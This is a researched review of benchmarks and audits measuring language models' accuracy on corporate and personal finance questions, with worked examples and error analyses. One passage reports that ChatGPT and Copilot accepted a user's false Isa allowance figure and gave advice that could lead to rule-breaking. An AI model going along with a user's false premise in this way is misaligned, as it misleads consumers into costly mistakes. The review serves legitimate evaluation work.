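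Matlin and colleagues left Google's models out of the table because one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written the questions. They report its score separately as 79.3%, which means its answers differed from its own key on about one question in five. During the test it saw only the question, without the source document it had used to write the key. Some of the misses are probably mistakes, and others may come from questions that don't contain enough information to determine the answer.

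FinForge's introduction lists macroeconomics and securitised investments (securities backed by pools of loans) among the eleven branches, but its results table has no column for either. Some questions on them may fall under headings such as "public and international finance", but without separate scores, the evidence on these two branches has to come from other tests.

### How many questions each branch has

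The paper doesn't publish the number of questions per branch, but we can infer it from the scores, because each score is a whole number of correct answers divided by the size of the branch. For example, the ethics scores all fit a set of 16 questions, where 87.5% is 14 correct answers and 81.2% is 13. The sizes below are inferred, but they fit the published scores and add up to 5,000. Weighting the branch scores of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, by these sizes also gives exactly its published overall score of 72.5%.

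| Branch | Questions (inferred) | Margin of error at a score of 75% | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance and valuation | 2,240 | ±1.8 points | 69.0% |
| Investment and portfolio management | 665 | ±3.3 | 72.6% |
| Regulation and compliance | 408 | ±4.2 | 80.4% |
| Markets and derivatives | 366 | ±4.4 | 83.9% |
| Public and international finance | 363 | ±4.5 | 79.9% |
| Personal finance and wealth management | 300 | ±4.9 | 64.0% |
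| Alternative investments and real estate | 254 | ±5.3 | 70.9% |
| Financial accounting and reporting | 226 | ±5.6 | 68.6% |
| Behavioural and quantitative finance | 122 | ±7.7 | 77.9% |
| Financial technology | 40 | ±13.4 | 87.5% |
| Ethics and governance | 16 | ±21.2 | 87.5% |

The margins come from the usual formula for a 95% interval, 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. This formula is unreliable for ethics, which has only 16 questions, so each one changes the score by six points. The Wilson interval is better for small samples, and for 14 right answers out of 16 it runs from 64% to 97%. FinForge's high ethics scores therefore don't contradict the CFA studies, in which ethics was a weak subject.

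Personal finance has enough questions for a rough comparison. Qwen's 13-point gap between corporate and personal finance is too large to be due to chance. In personal finance, GPT-4o answered 196 questions correctly and Qwen answered 183, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Corporate finance makes up 45% of the test, so the overall score depends heavily on that branch. If every branch counted equally, Llama 3.3 70B would score 76.6% instead of 72.5%.

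Oddly, OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, scored higher overall (60.8%) than the larger OLMo 2 32B (56.7%). With 5,000 questions, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Matlin and colleagues take results like this as evidence that size alone doesn't make a model good at finance. Alternatively, the test software may have misread some of the larger model's answers, lowering its score.

### Quantitative questions and conceptual errors

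Matlin and colleagues write that models do worst on quantitative questions, which seems to conflict with their claim that models tend to fail at conceptual reasoning rather than simple arithmetic.

Both claims can be true, because the first is about the type of question and the second is about the cause of the error. For example, a model could get 40 of 100 calculation questions wrong, 28 because it chose the wrong method and 12 because it miscalculated. It could also get 15 of 100 conceptual questions wrong. Calculation questions would be harder for this model, but 43 of its 55 errors (28 + 15) would be conceptual.

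The paper's example of a conceptual failure is a mistake about depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on an asset. Say a machine costs 50,000 and the company expects to sell it for 5,000 after five years. Spreading the loss evenly gives (50,000 − 5,000) / 5, or 9,000 a year. A model that leaves out the resale value gets 50,000 / 5, or 10,000.

However, the paper publishes no figures for either claim. It doesn't report accuracy by question type or how many wrong answers the experts classified as conceptual or arithmetic. The claim about causes is plausible, since the error counts from BizBench and from the reasoning models in the CFA study by Yao and colleagues are consistent with it.

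The branch scores are also hard to interpret without accuracy by question type. If personal finance has more calculation questions than regulation, its low score might have little to do with the subject.

### The questions that experts rejected

The experts approved 70% of the 500 questions they reviewed, all of which the model judge had already passed. Allowing for sampling error, this means the full set contains roughly 1,300 to 1,700 flawed questions. Matlin and colleagues present the 30-point difference between the experts' approval rate and the judge's 100% as a measure of the judge's limits, but the judge's rate could only be 100% because the sample included only questions it had passed.

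This may be partly because the judge was no better than the writer. The introduction describes the judge as a more advanced model, but according to the limitations section, Gemini 2.5 Flash did both the writing and the evaluation.

Most of the rejected questions had no factual errors but were ambiguous or left out an assumption that the answer depended on. For example, the payment on the loan from the first section is 1,169 a month with monthly compounding, but 1,163 with half-yearly compounding, which lenders in Canada usually use to quote fixed mortgage rates. A question that offers both figures without specifying the compounding convention has no single right answer.

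Flaws on this scale make the overall scores hard to interpret. If 30% of the questions are flawed, Qwen could have scored 77.1% by answering every sound question correctly and matching the key on 24% of the flawed ones, or by answering 84% of the sound questions correctly and matching the key on 60% of the flawed ones.

The flawed questions may be concentrated in personal finance, though the paper doesn't break down the experts' verdicts by branch. Matlin and colleagues attribute the low scores in personal finance to the need to weigh taxes, access to cash and risk at the same time. Such questions also have to supply the most background. Whether someone should repay a mortgage early or save for retirement depends on their tax rate, their other debts, their employer's pension contributions and the country they live in. By contrast, the price of an option depends on a short list of inputs that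 a question writer is unlikely to forget.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Qwen correctly answers 90% of sound questions and 40% of flawed ones in every branch. For flaws alone to explain its scores, 58% of the personal finance questions would have to be flawed, compared with 32% in corporate finance and 5% in markets and derivatives. That seems too extreme. But if 45% of the personal finance questions and 30% of the corporate finance questions were flawed, flaws would still account for 7.5 points of the 13-point gap between those two branches.

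The scores give mixed evidence on whether flawed questions explain the difficulty of personal finance. Llama 3.3 70B beat OLMo 2 7B by 19 points in personal finance and by only 11 in markets and derivatives. If most personal finance questions had no definite answer, strong and weak models would score about the same on them, so at least some of the difficulty is real. However, Qwen beat Llama 3.3 70B in corporate finance and in markets but scored three points lower in personal finance, as would happen if flawed questions limited the scores of better models. The team could test this by publishing the verdicts by branch, although a proportional sample of 500 contains only about 30 personal finance questions.

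### Questions built from a worked solution

A team at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, tried to avoid bad questions by writing the solution first. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, released in May 2026, describes the team's two finance sets, one with 685 questions based on a corporate finance textbook and the other with 199 based on a personal finance textbook.

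For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a chain of steps that combines several ideas from a chapter, then writes a problem that requires those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks whether each step follows and whether exactly one option matches the result, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Questions that fail go back for repair up to three times. Every question has five options, the last of which is "None of the above". The team kept only questions meant to be hard. Generating both finance sets cost about $230.

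One of the corporate finance questions gives a company's debts and shares and asks for two ratios after investors swap their convertible bonds for shares. After the swap, the company has 400 million in liabilities, of which 200 million is financial debt such as loans, and 600 million in equity. Financial debt as a share of capital is 200 / (200 + 600), or 25%. A model that counts unpaid supplier bills and other non-financial liabilities as financial debt gets 400 / (400 + 600), or 40%, which is one of the wrong options. The arithmetic is simple, so almost any wrong answer will come from a conceptual error.

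A doctoral student in finance independently solved a random sample of 80 corporate and 22 personal finance questions and found no errors in the answer key. The personal finance sample is small enough that a true error rate as high as 13% could still produce this result. The student also checked questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had missed, since a strong model's answer is likely to be marked wrong when the key is wrong. Only one of these 73 questions (47 in corporate finance and 26 in personal finance) had a wrong key, so nearly all of the two models' mistakes were real.

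The paper gives scores by topic. Adding these up produces the following totals:

| Model | Corporate finance | Personal finance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.1% | 93.5% | −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 91.5% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 80.9% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.5% | 80.9% | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 61.8% | 63.8% | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 64.8% | +4.8 |
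| Qwen3-32B | 68.2% | 49.2% | −19.0 |

The other five open models scored between one and four points lower in personal finance than in corporate finance. There are only 199 personal finance questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The clear exceptions are Qwen3-32B, which is much weaker in personal finance, and GPT-4.1-mini, which is much stronger.

The two leading models also wrote and vetted the questions. The clean answer key suggests that their lead doesn't come from sharing its mistakes, but a model may still do better on the kind of problems it tends to write. GPT-5.4 might have done better with more reasoning. Across all the team's sets, it wrote about 740 tokens per question, the fewest of the six commercial models, while GPT-4.1-mini wrote about 2,100.

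*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* rates its personal finance set as much harder than its corporate finance set, with difficulty scores of 0.501 and 0.321. It defines difficulty as the best model's error rate, but these scores match the error rates of Qwen3-32B, the best open model, rather than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed only 6.5% of the personal finance questions. The two sets differed little in difficulty for the strongest models.

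The team sorted its questions by the kind of thinking they require. Five of the six commercial models had their lowest personal finance score in the "apply" category, which covers using or calculating with a known method. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82% there and at least 96% in every other category. The corporate finance results showed no such pattern. The personal finance scores may mean that calculation is harder for the models, but "apply" is only a loose stand-in for calculation questions, because questions in the other categories can require calculation too.

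### Terminology and calculation in XFinBench

*XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) uses exercises with published solutions from three graduate textbooks, on corporate finance, derivatives, and money and banking. GPT-4o rewrote the exercises as true-or-false statements, multiple-choice questions with three options, and calculations with a single numerical answer. About a third of the rewritten questions failed a check by the same model, which left 4,235. Human reviewers, who could see the original solutions, gave 98% of the answers high marks for correctness.

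The best text-only model, the September 2024 preview of o1, scored 67.3%. This was 12.5 points behind three people with master's degrees in finance, who could use ordinary calculators but not books. In these overall scores, a calculation is correct only if it matches the answer key exactly. When Zhang and colleagues allowed an error of 0.5%, o1's score on calculations without tables rose from 34.2% to 62.0%, and the experts' score rose from 63.8% to 77.6%. With the same tolerance, the overall scores would be roughly 78% for o1 and 86% for the experts. More than a third of the reported gap therefore comes from rounding and similar small differences.

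The benchmark also reports scores for five abilities, and these do allow the 0.5% tolerance:

| Ability | o1 | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding terminology | 88.9% | 91.0% | 2.1 points |
| Reasoning about time, such as discounting future payments | 59.1% | 79.5% | 20.4 |
| Forecasting from economic theory | 74.7% | 86.2% | 11.5 |
| Comparing possible scenarios | 60.1% | 75.8% | 15.7 |
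| Numerical modelling, mostly with company accounts | 66.5% | 78.0% | 11.5 |

The score for o1 is 22 points lower on numerical modelling than on terminology, but the questions differ in format as well as in whether they test concepts or calculation. Three-quarters of the terminology questions are true-or-false and nearly all the rest are multiple choice, while 99% of the numerical modelling questions require a figure and offer no options. Blind guessing would score about 45% on the terminology questions and almost nothing on the modelling ones. Correcting for guessing lowers o1's terminology score to about 80% and reduces the gap to 13 or 14 points. The same correction reduces the experts' gap from 13 points to between 5 and 6.

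Zhang and colleagues had people examine 400 of o1's responses to find out what went wrong in calculations. The main problems were rounding too early and using a wrong or incomplete formula. In one answer, o1 rounded a figure too early and also made a conceptual error, pricing an American option without considering that its owner can use it at any time before it expires. Across the sample, formula errors were more common where the reasoning was wrong, and rounding errors often appeared in otherwise correct work.

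The scores for o1 are now out of date. The Vector Institute team also ran its models on XFinBench, and the best one scored 75.6% (an error rate of 24.4%). The two results may not use the same marking rules, and some of the improvement may also come from contamination. When asked to guess a hidden wrong option, models succeeded much more often on XFinBench than on the new textbook sets, which suggests that they had seen some XFinBench questions before.

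### Do the sets rank the branches alike?

XFinBench can't be used to rank the branches, because it reports accuracy by ability and format and its sources include no personal finance textbook. The only remaining comparison that two sets share is between corporate and personal finance. In FinForge, models score well below their corporate finance level in personal finance. In the Vector Institute sets, the strongest models do almost equally well in both, and three smaller commercial models do better in personal finance.

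Newer models may have closed the gap, but the two sets also mean different things by personal finance. One Vector Institute question in this branch asks about an investor who splits money equally between two assets, with expected returns of 6% and 14% and standard deviations of 8% and 12%. The chance of a loss is 2.28%, which corresponds to two standard deviations below the average. The average return is 10%, so the portfolio's standard deviation must be 5%, and the model has to find the correlation ρ between the assets:

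0.05² = 0.5² × 0.08² + 0.5² × 0.12² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × ρ × 0.08 × 0.12

This gives ρ = −0.5625. The question supplies every number and has one answer, but few households would ask it. It resembles FinForge's questions on portfolio management more than a decision about taxes and savings.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of models. On both tests, Qwen models scored lower in personal finance than in corporate finance, by 13 points for Qwen 3 235B on FinForge and 19 points for Qwen3-32B on the Vector Institute sets. OpenAI's models did comparatively well in personal finance. GPT-4o had the highest score in that branch on FinForge, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 11 points higher in it than in corporate finance. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the hardest branch may differ between models.

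Scores vary more between topics within personal finance than between the two branches. On portfolio diversification, all six commercial models in the Vector Institute's test got at least 14 of 19 questions right, and three got 18 or more. On debt and mortgages, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 13 of 19, GPT-5.4 got 10, and three open models got none. Blind guessing would score zero only about once in 70 attempts, so these three probably made the same mistake repeatedly or failed to give a usable answer. The paper describes the open models as particularly weak on insurance and questions that depend on a country's rules. Each topic has at most 20 questions, so the exact scores mean little, but ordinary customers are likely to want help with mortgages, tax and insurance.

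## Personal finance: questions from consumers and bank customers

Suppose someone with £10,000 to spare asks whether to pay off part of a mortgage or put the money into a savings account. The mortgage costs 4% a year and the account pays 4.75%. If the interest is tax-free, saving earns £475 in the first year and repaying saves £400, so the account is better, but if the person pays 40% tax on the interest, only £285 is left and repaying is better. If they have no other savings and might lose their job, it may be worth keeping the money in savings whatever the rates, because a lender won't normally return a repayment. Shares might earn more than either option, but they could also lose a third of their value.

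The arithmetic in these questions is trivial, but the answers depend on facts that the person asking may not mention and on tax rules that differ between countries and change from year to year. A model can get a figure wrong, apply a wrong or outdated rule, or answer without asking for a fact it needs. The questions in FinForge and the Vector Institute's sets were meant to supply every necessary fact, so they can't test whether a model asks for missing ones.

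### Savings, deposits and loans

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *BankMathBench*, tested the calculations that customers bring to a bank. The team, from the South Korean online bank KakaoBank and the university KAIST, produced 13,839 questions in Korean and English and set aside a fifth of them for testing. There are three levels:

- *Basic* questions concern one deposit, savings plan or loan.
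- *Intermediate* questions compare two products.
- *Advanced* questions add conditions to a single product, such as tax on the interest, a lower rate for early withdrawal or a change in a variable rate.

GPT-4o wrote the questions. For each one, GPT-4o or o1-mini wrote two executable solutions, and the team kept the question only if their results matched. Two banking professionals then reviewed the whole set and corrected mistakes.

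One intermediate question compares two ways of saving for two years: a single deposit of 5,000,000 won at 3.5% compound interest, and payments of 200,000 won a month at 4% simple interest. It asks how far apart the final amounts are. The deposit grows to

5,000,000 × 1.035² = 5,356,125

In the savings plan, the first payment earns interest for 24 months, the second for 23 and the last for one. That makes 24 × 25 / 2 = 300 months of interest on 200,000 won, at a twelfth of 4% per month:

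200,000 × 300 × 0.04 / 12 = 200,000

Adding the 4,800,000 won paid in gives 5,000,000, so the difference is 356,125 won.

Lee and colleagues reproduce a wrong answer in which a model calculated a figure for a savings plan by multiplying a year's payments by 1.04 and doubling the result. This gives every payment 12 months of interest, although the average payment earns 12.5 months. The model also made an arithmetic error, writing 4,993,920 instead of 4,992,000. Its answer is still only 0.12% too low, so it would fall within the 0.2% tolerance that Tang and colleagues use.

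BankMathBench requires an exact match, which catches this mistake but also fails some answers with sound reasoning. One basic question is what 500,000 won a month becomes after two years at an "annual compound interest rate" of 5.2%. The formula used for the answer key compounds monthly at a twelfth of that rate, which gives about 12,672,000 won. But 5.2% could also be the yearly rate after compounding, which would give about 12,656,000 won, and the question doesn't specify which is meant.

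These are the scores on the English questions:

| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.7% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.6% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar questions | 66.2% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained and given a calculator | 85.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% |

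Results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, suggest that the sharp drop in scores between the basic and intermediate levels comes mostly from arithmetic errors rather than a failure to reason about two products at once. After training, it matched the answer key on 9.2% of the comparisons. When the team also had it pass each formula to a calculator, it matched 92.7%, a higher share than on single products. The calculator could not have helped that much if the formulas had been wrong.

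At the advanced level, the trained model without a calculator matched the answer key on only 1.8% of the English questions, but half of its answers were within 1.9% of the right figure. An error of 1.9% is large compared with the interest, because most of a savings payout is the customer's own money. In the savings plan above, 1.9% of the total is 95,000 won, almost half of the interest.

With the calculator, about a quarter of the advanced answers were still wrong, and those errors are probably conceptual. In one published example, a customer withdraws a deposit after 13 weeks, which cuts the rate from 5.6% to 3.36%. The model calculated the interest at 5.6%, so its answer was two-thirds too high.

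Lee and colleagues don't break down the three commercial models' errors by cause, and those models had no calculator. The newest of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from June 2025. Sugiura and colleagues recorded near-perfect bookkeeping scores in 2026, which suggests that today's leading models would do much better. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers can cheaply reduce arithmetic errors by giving it a calculator.

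### Credit card agreements

Questions about credit cards depend less on standard formulas and more on the contract. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,800 questions that people with training in finance wrote about 27 card agreements, mostly American. Each model received the full agreement, typically about 9,000 words long, and a question about fees, interest or payments. The team ran each of 11 models once with chain of thought and once with program of thought.

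With a tolerance of 5%, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 77.6% writing out its steps in words and 79.1% writing code. GPT-5 scored 76.7% and 79.0%, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.9% and 79.2%. All three models date from 2025. Code helped weaker models more. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rose from 69.6% to 75.8%. With code, all 11 models scored between 71.6% and 79.2%, despite large differences in size.

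The gains from code give a rough idea of how many errors were arithmetic. Code removed about a tenth of GPT-OSS-120B's errors and a fifth of Llama's. Reading the answers gives a similar picture. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, allowing more than one label per answer:

| Error | Answers affected |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula or contract rule | 35 |
| Missed condition | 27 |
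| Unnecessary extra steps | 9 |
| Numerical error, including miscounted days | 7 |
| Misunderstood question | 4 |

The first two rows show conceptual errors. In typical cases, models applied the interest rate for purchases to a cash withdrawal, or charged a penalty rate when nothing had triggered it. A missed condition might be a minimum fee or a deadline.

Comparisons caused the most trouble. In a statistical model of GPT-OSS-120B's results, questions that required comparing two amounts had 74% lower odds of a correct answer, other things being equal. That would reduce a 79% chance of a correct answer to about 50%. Card agreements contain many such comparisons because many charges are "the greater of" a fixed sum and a percentage.

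Retrieval didn't solve this. On a sample of 140 questions, giving GPT-OSS-120B eight relevant passages instead of the whole agreement lowered its score from 85.5% to 80.1%. The sample is small, so the drop could be due to chance, but the passages sometimes left out an exception from another part of the agreement, which could plausibly explain it.

Part of the remaining 20% may come from the test setup. The team limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which can cut off a reasoning model before it finishes, and some models gave no usable answer for as many as 7% of the questions.

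The study doesn't estimate what the errors would cost, but one of its questions makes it possible to calculate this. A cardholder needs cash now and wants to repay the debt with no more than $200 of the pay due in 15 days. The card charges a 5% fee on cash withdrawals and 29.24% annual interest from the first day. Fifteen days' interest is 29.24% × 15 / 365, or 1.20%, so each dollar withdrawn costs 1.05 × 1.012 = 1.0626 dollars to repay. The cardholder can therefore withdraw at most 200 / 1.0626, or $188.21.

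| Mistake | Advised withdrawal | Owed after 15 days | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $188.21 | $200.00 | $0 |
| Interest left out | $190.48 | $202.40 | $2.40 |
| Fee left out | $197.63 | $210.00 | $10.00 |
| Both left out | $200.00 | $212.52 | $12.52 |

A small mistake in a model's answer can trigger a larger charge for the customer. One card agreement sets the minimum monthly payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater. On a balance of $600, a model that overlooks the $15 floor would advise paying $12. If the card charges $30 for a missed minimum payment, the customer would owe that fee for being $3 short.

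Hiray and colleagues argue that the errors hurt poorer cardholders most, because penalties and restrictions involve more conditions. That is reasonable, but their data don't directly confirm it. Questions with terms related to financial hardship were no harder for the model after controlling for the other features (p = 0.68).

### Audits of public chatbots

The bank and credit card tests gave the models all the facts and rules they needed, apart from some unstated conventions, but consumers usually type a short question and expect the chatbot to know the rules. The largest recent audit of chatbots' answers to such questions is Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026). Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are unreliable.

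*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports on a test in which Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on subjects such as debt, pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax. The 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time on average. Free models passed 37% of the time and paid models 51%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, passed 61% of the time. On hard questions, which combine several tax rules with precise figures, the average was 12%, and Claude Opus 5 passed about a third.

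On the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, the average was a surprisingly low 54%. Experts interviewed in *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Bisaha, 2026) said that chatbots can get the fundamentals right but may struggle with nuance. Even 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained basic terms well. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, in which the two models defined 241 terms in simple language. Staff rated the accuracy highly, although asking the models to write for an eight-year-old led to some misleading images, such as "magic" money from a debit card.

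Saturn's marking probably explains much of the difference. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a model got each required point right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a question with 12 required points 54% of the time (0.95¹²). Hard questions presumably have more required points, so the fall from 54% to 12% can't be attributed to calculation alone.

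The breakdown of failures supports this explanation. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of failures, and other kinds of incompleteness for 37.1%. If Saturn had passed all of those answers, the average would have been about 75%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated rules for 2.3%, together about one in 20 of all answers.

Those rarer errors can be expensive. Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension tax rule in a way that could have cost a user £17,500, according to *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), the Chinese portal 金融界's summary of Financial Times reporting. In another test, a model invented a rule that lets people stop repaying a British student loan by moving abroad.

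In a smaller test in 2026, the consumer association Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five tools. Its researchers gave marks out of 20 for accuracy and four other qualities, such as clarity. Gemini had the highest accuracy mark, 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity the lowest, 58%. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI reported different results when it ran ChatGPT with search switched on.

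Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had ended in October 2024. ChatGPT referred people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists, and listed a savings product that has never existed. When asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini described a 60- to 180-day "look-back period", whereas British insurers usually ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. The question hadn't mentioned Britain, and the chatbots assumed a country instead of asking.

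Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes an earlier Which? test, from September 2025, in which researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The figure was deliberately wrong, as the annual limit for an Isa, a British tax-free savings or investment account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure and gave advice that could have led the user to break the rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. All five products have since moved to newer models, but the two tests can't show how much they have improved because Which? used different questions in 2026.

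### Asking for missing facts

A mortgage question in the 2026 test shows why the choice of follow-up questions matters. Researchers at Which? asked how much they could borrow, without giving any details. If a chatbot asked, they said they earned £35,000 and had £10,000 for a deposit. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both the salary and the deposit. Gemini and Google's AI Overviews at first asked only about the salary.

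Suppose a lender offers up to 4.5 times salary and requires a 10% deposit. Based on salary alone, someone earning £35,000 could borrow £157,500. But if they have only £10,000 for a deposit, they can buy a home costing at most £100,000, so they can borrow at most £90,000. A chatbot that never asks about the deposit could apply the salary rule correctly and still overstate the loan by £67,500.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests newer models in conversations based on 361 difficult finance questions. GPT-5.6 Sol played different clients, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra served as the assistants, and GPT-6 Astra graded the advice against criteria written by experts. On 99 of the questions (27%), the quality of the advice repeatedly depended on which client was asking. Some clients may volunteer the necessary facts while others have to be asked, though the differences could have other causes. Because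 models played the clients and graded the advice, results might differ in real conversations. Dai and colleagues test the effect of missing facts more directly by removing them from exam-style questions, and a later section covers their results.

### Whether people notice bad advice

Wrong advice does more harm when people don't recognise it, and Randall notes that the wrong answers in Saturn's test were as fluent and authoritative as the right ones. In the survey of 4,189 British adults that Laughlin cites, around half of those who used AI trusted its information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. About one in six always or often relied on it for financial advice.

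In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 19% said that following a chatbot's financial advice had cost them more than $100, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of* (2026). The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform, and relied on people's own accounts. A loss also doesn't prove that the advice was bad, since investments made on sound advice can lose money.

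In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), each participant played an investor with an assigned profile. A model interviewed them about their preferences, then discussed whether particular companies would suit them. Because the researchers had written the profiles, they could judge whether the advice fitted without relying on investment returns, which depend partly on luck. Participants judged the advice poorly and were more satisfied with an extroverted version of the adviser, although its advice was worse. They may have been less careful because they had no money of their own at stake, and the models tested were those of early 2025.

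People's readiness to believe a chatbot could also be useful when the chatbot is right. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, talked to people about common misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance predicts the market. The researchers had put explanations from finance professors into the model's prompt. People using an ordinary chatbot don't have those explanations, and may not have a human adviser to check with either. According to 金融界, only about 9% of British adults receive regulated financial advice.

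## Corporate finance: calculations from company accounts

Company accounts usually contain every figure a calculation needs, but a model has to pick them out from hundreds of others, many with similar names. The balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one day. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over a period, and the cash flow statement shows money coming in and going out. Chinese companies, which several recent tests use, publish each statement for the whole group and again for the parent company alone. Most figures also appear beside the matching figure for an earlier date or period.

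FinQA and TAT-QA used short extracts from company reports. Newer tests use whole financial statements, so the model has to decide which figures belong in the calculation.

### How to calculate return on equity

Return on equity compares a company's profit with the money that its shareholders have in the business. For an invented group in 2025, the calculation has five steps:

1. *Choose the definition.* Equity is what the group owns minus what it owes. Here, return on equity is the profit belonging to the parent company's shareholders, divided by the average of their equity at the start and end of the year.
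2. *Find the lines.* The group made 140 million, but 14 million of that belongs to outside investors who own part of a subsidiary. That leaves 126 million. The parent's shareholders had equity of 1,000 million at the end of 2025.
3. *Match the periods.* Profit builds up over a year, while equity is a balance on a single day. The calculation therefore also needs the equity at the end of 2024, which was 800 million. The average is 900 million.
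4. *Fix the units.* Both figures have to be in millions, even if one comes from a table in thousands.
5. *Compute.* 126 / 900 = 14.0%.

| Working | Return on equity | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 126 / 900 | 14.0% | none |
| 126 / 1,000 | 12.6% | year-end equity instead of the average |
| 126 / 800 | 15.8% | opening equity instead of the average |
| 140 / 900 | 15.6% | outside investors' profit included |
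| 126 / 900,000 | 0.014% | equity left in thousands |

The division is correct in every row. If equity grows by a share g during the year, dividing by year-end equity instead of average equity multiplies the answer by (1 + g/2) / (1 + g). When equity grows by 25%, as here, the answer is 10% too low. When it grows by less than about 2%, the answer is less than 1% too low, so it would pass a test with a 1% tolerance.

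A ratio calculation can go wrong through a conceptual error, such as using year-end equity when the definition calls for the average, or a reading error, such as copying a figure from the wrong column. Some analysts use year-end equity, so a question that doesn't define the ratio can have two defensible answers.

### The Cognitive Complexity Benchmark

*Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of calculation on real accounts. Its Cognitive Complexity Benchmark, released in January 2026, uses 95 annual reports, covering five years for each of 19 Chinese companies that make baijiu, a grain spirit. For each report, the models received the six main statements as text that software had extracted from scanned pages, and had to produce 14 indicators, including return on equity.

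The team compared direct answers, chain of thought and its own version of program of thought. In that version, the model lists the figures it needs and describes the formula in words, then writes the program from that list. If the program crashes or returns a blank, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three times.

| Where the figures are | Qwen3-235B: direct | Chain of thought | Code | GPT-oss-120B: direct | Chain of thought | Code |
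|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the accounts, no calculation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| In one statement | 64.3% | 74.6% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 80.4% | 78.0% |
| In two statements | 6.9% | 29.3% | 42.7% | 37.9% | 42.1% | 59.8% |

Two other tables in the paper list Qwen's direct score on the stated figure as 89.5%. Both models date from 2025. Zhao and colleagues call the drop an "arithmetic gap" and attribute it to language models predicting digits instead of calculating them.

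### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Arithmetic does not appear to be the main problem, because using code removed only a minority of the errors. On questions that needed two financial statements, Qwen got 70.7% wrong with chain of thought and 57.3% wrong with code, a reduction of about a fifth. For GPT-oss-120B, the reduction was about three-tenths. Most of the remaining errors must come from choosing and matching the figures, or from flaws in the programs, the source text or the answer key.

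Not all the errors that code removed were arithmetic. The current ratio divides a company's short-term assets by its short-term debts, and the quick ratio does the same after subtracting inventory (unsold goods) from the assets. Answering directly, Qwen got 88.4% of current ratios right but only 13.7% of quick ratios. Zhao and colleagues report that models often failed to deduct inventory correctly, which is a conceptual error if the model skips the step. With the code method, Qwen's score on quick ratios rose to 81.1%. The method requires the model to list its figures before calculating, which may have helped as much as the code did. GPT-oss-120B's score fell from 55.8% with chain of thought to 40.0% with code, so the method must have introduced other mistakes.

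Two indicators with the same arithmetic provide the clearest evidence. Receivable days measure how long customers take to pay:

365 / (revenue / average unpaid customer bills)

Inventory days measure how long goods stay in stock:

365 / (cost of goods sold / average inventory)

Using code, Qwen got 67.4% of receivable days calculations right but only 3.2% of inventory days calculations. Arithmetic can't explain that difference. Qwen also seems to have been able to find the cost of goods sold, since gross margin uses the same figure and Qwen got 89.5% of those calculations right. The paper doesn't explain the result. Qwen may have repeatedly mishandled the opening inventory, or the answer key may use a different definition from the one Qwen assumed.

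The scanned text probably caused some of the errors. Only one indicator, cash flow from operations, required no calculation. Six of the twelve combinations of model and method got it right for 88 of the 95 reports, and none did better. The other seven reports may have contained garbled text, or the answer key may have been wrong. But if a model misread figures at that rate (7.4%), independently, and needed three of them for a ratio, it would still have all three right 79% of the time (0.926³), well above Qwen's 42.7%.

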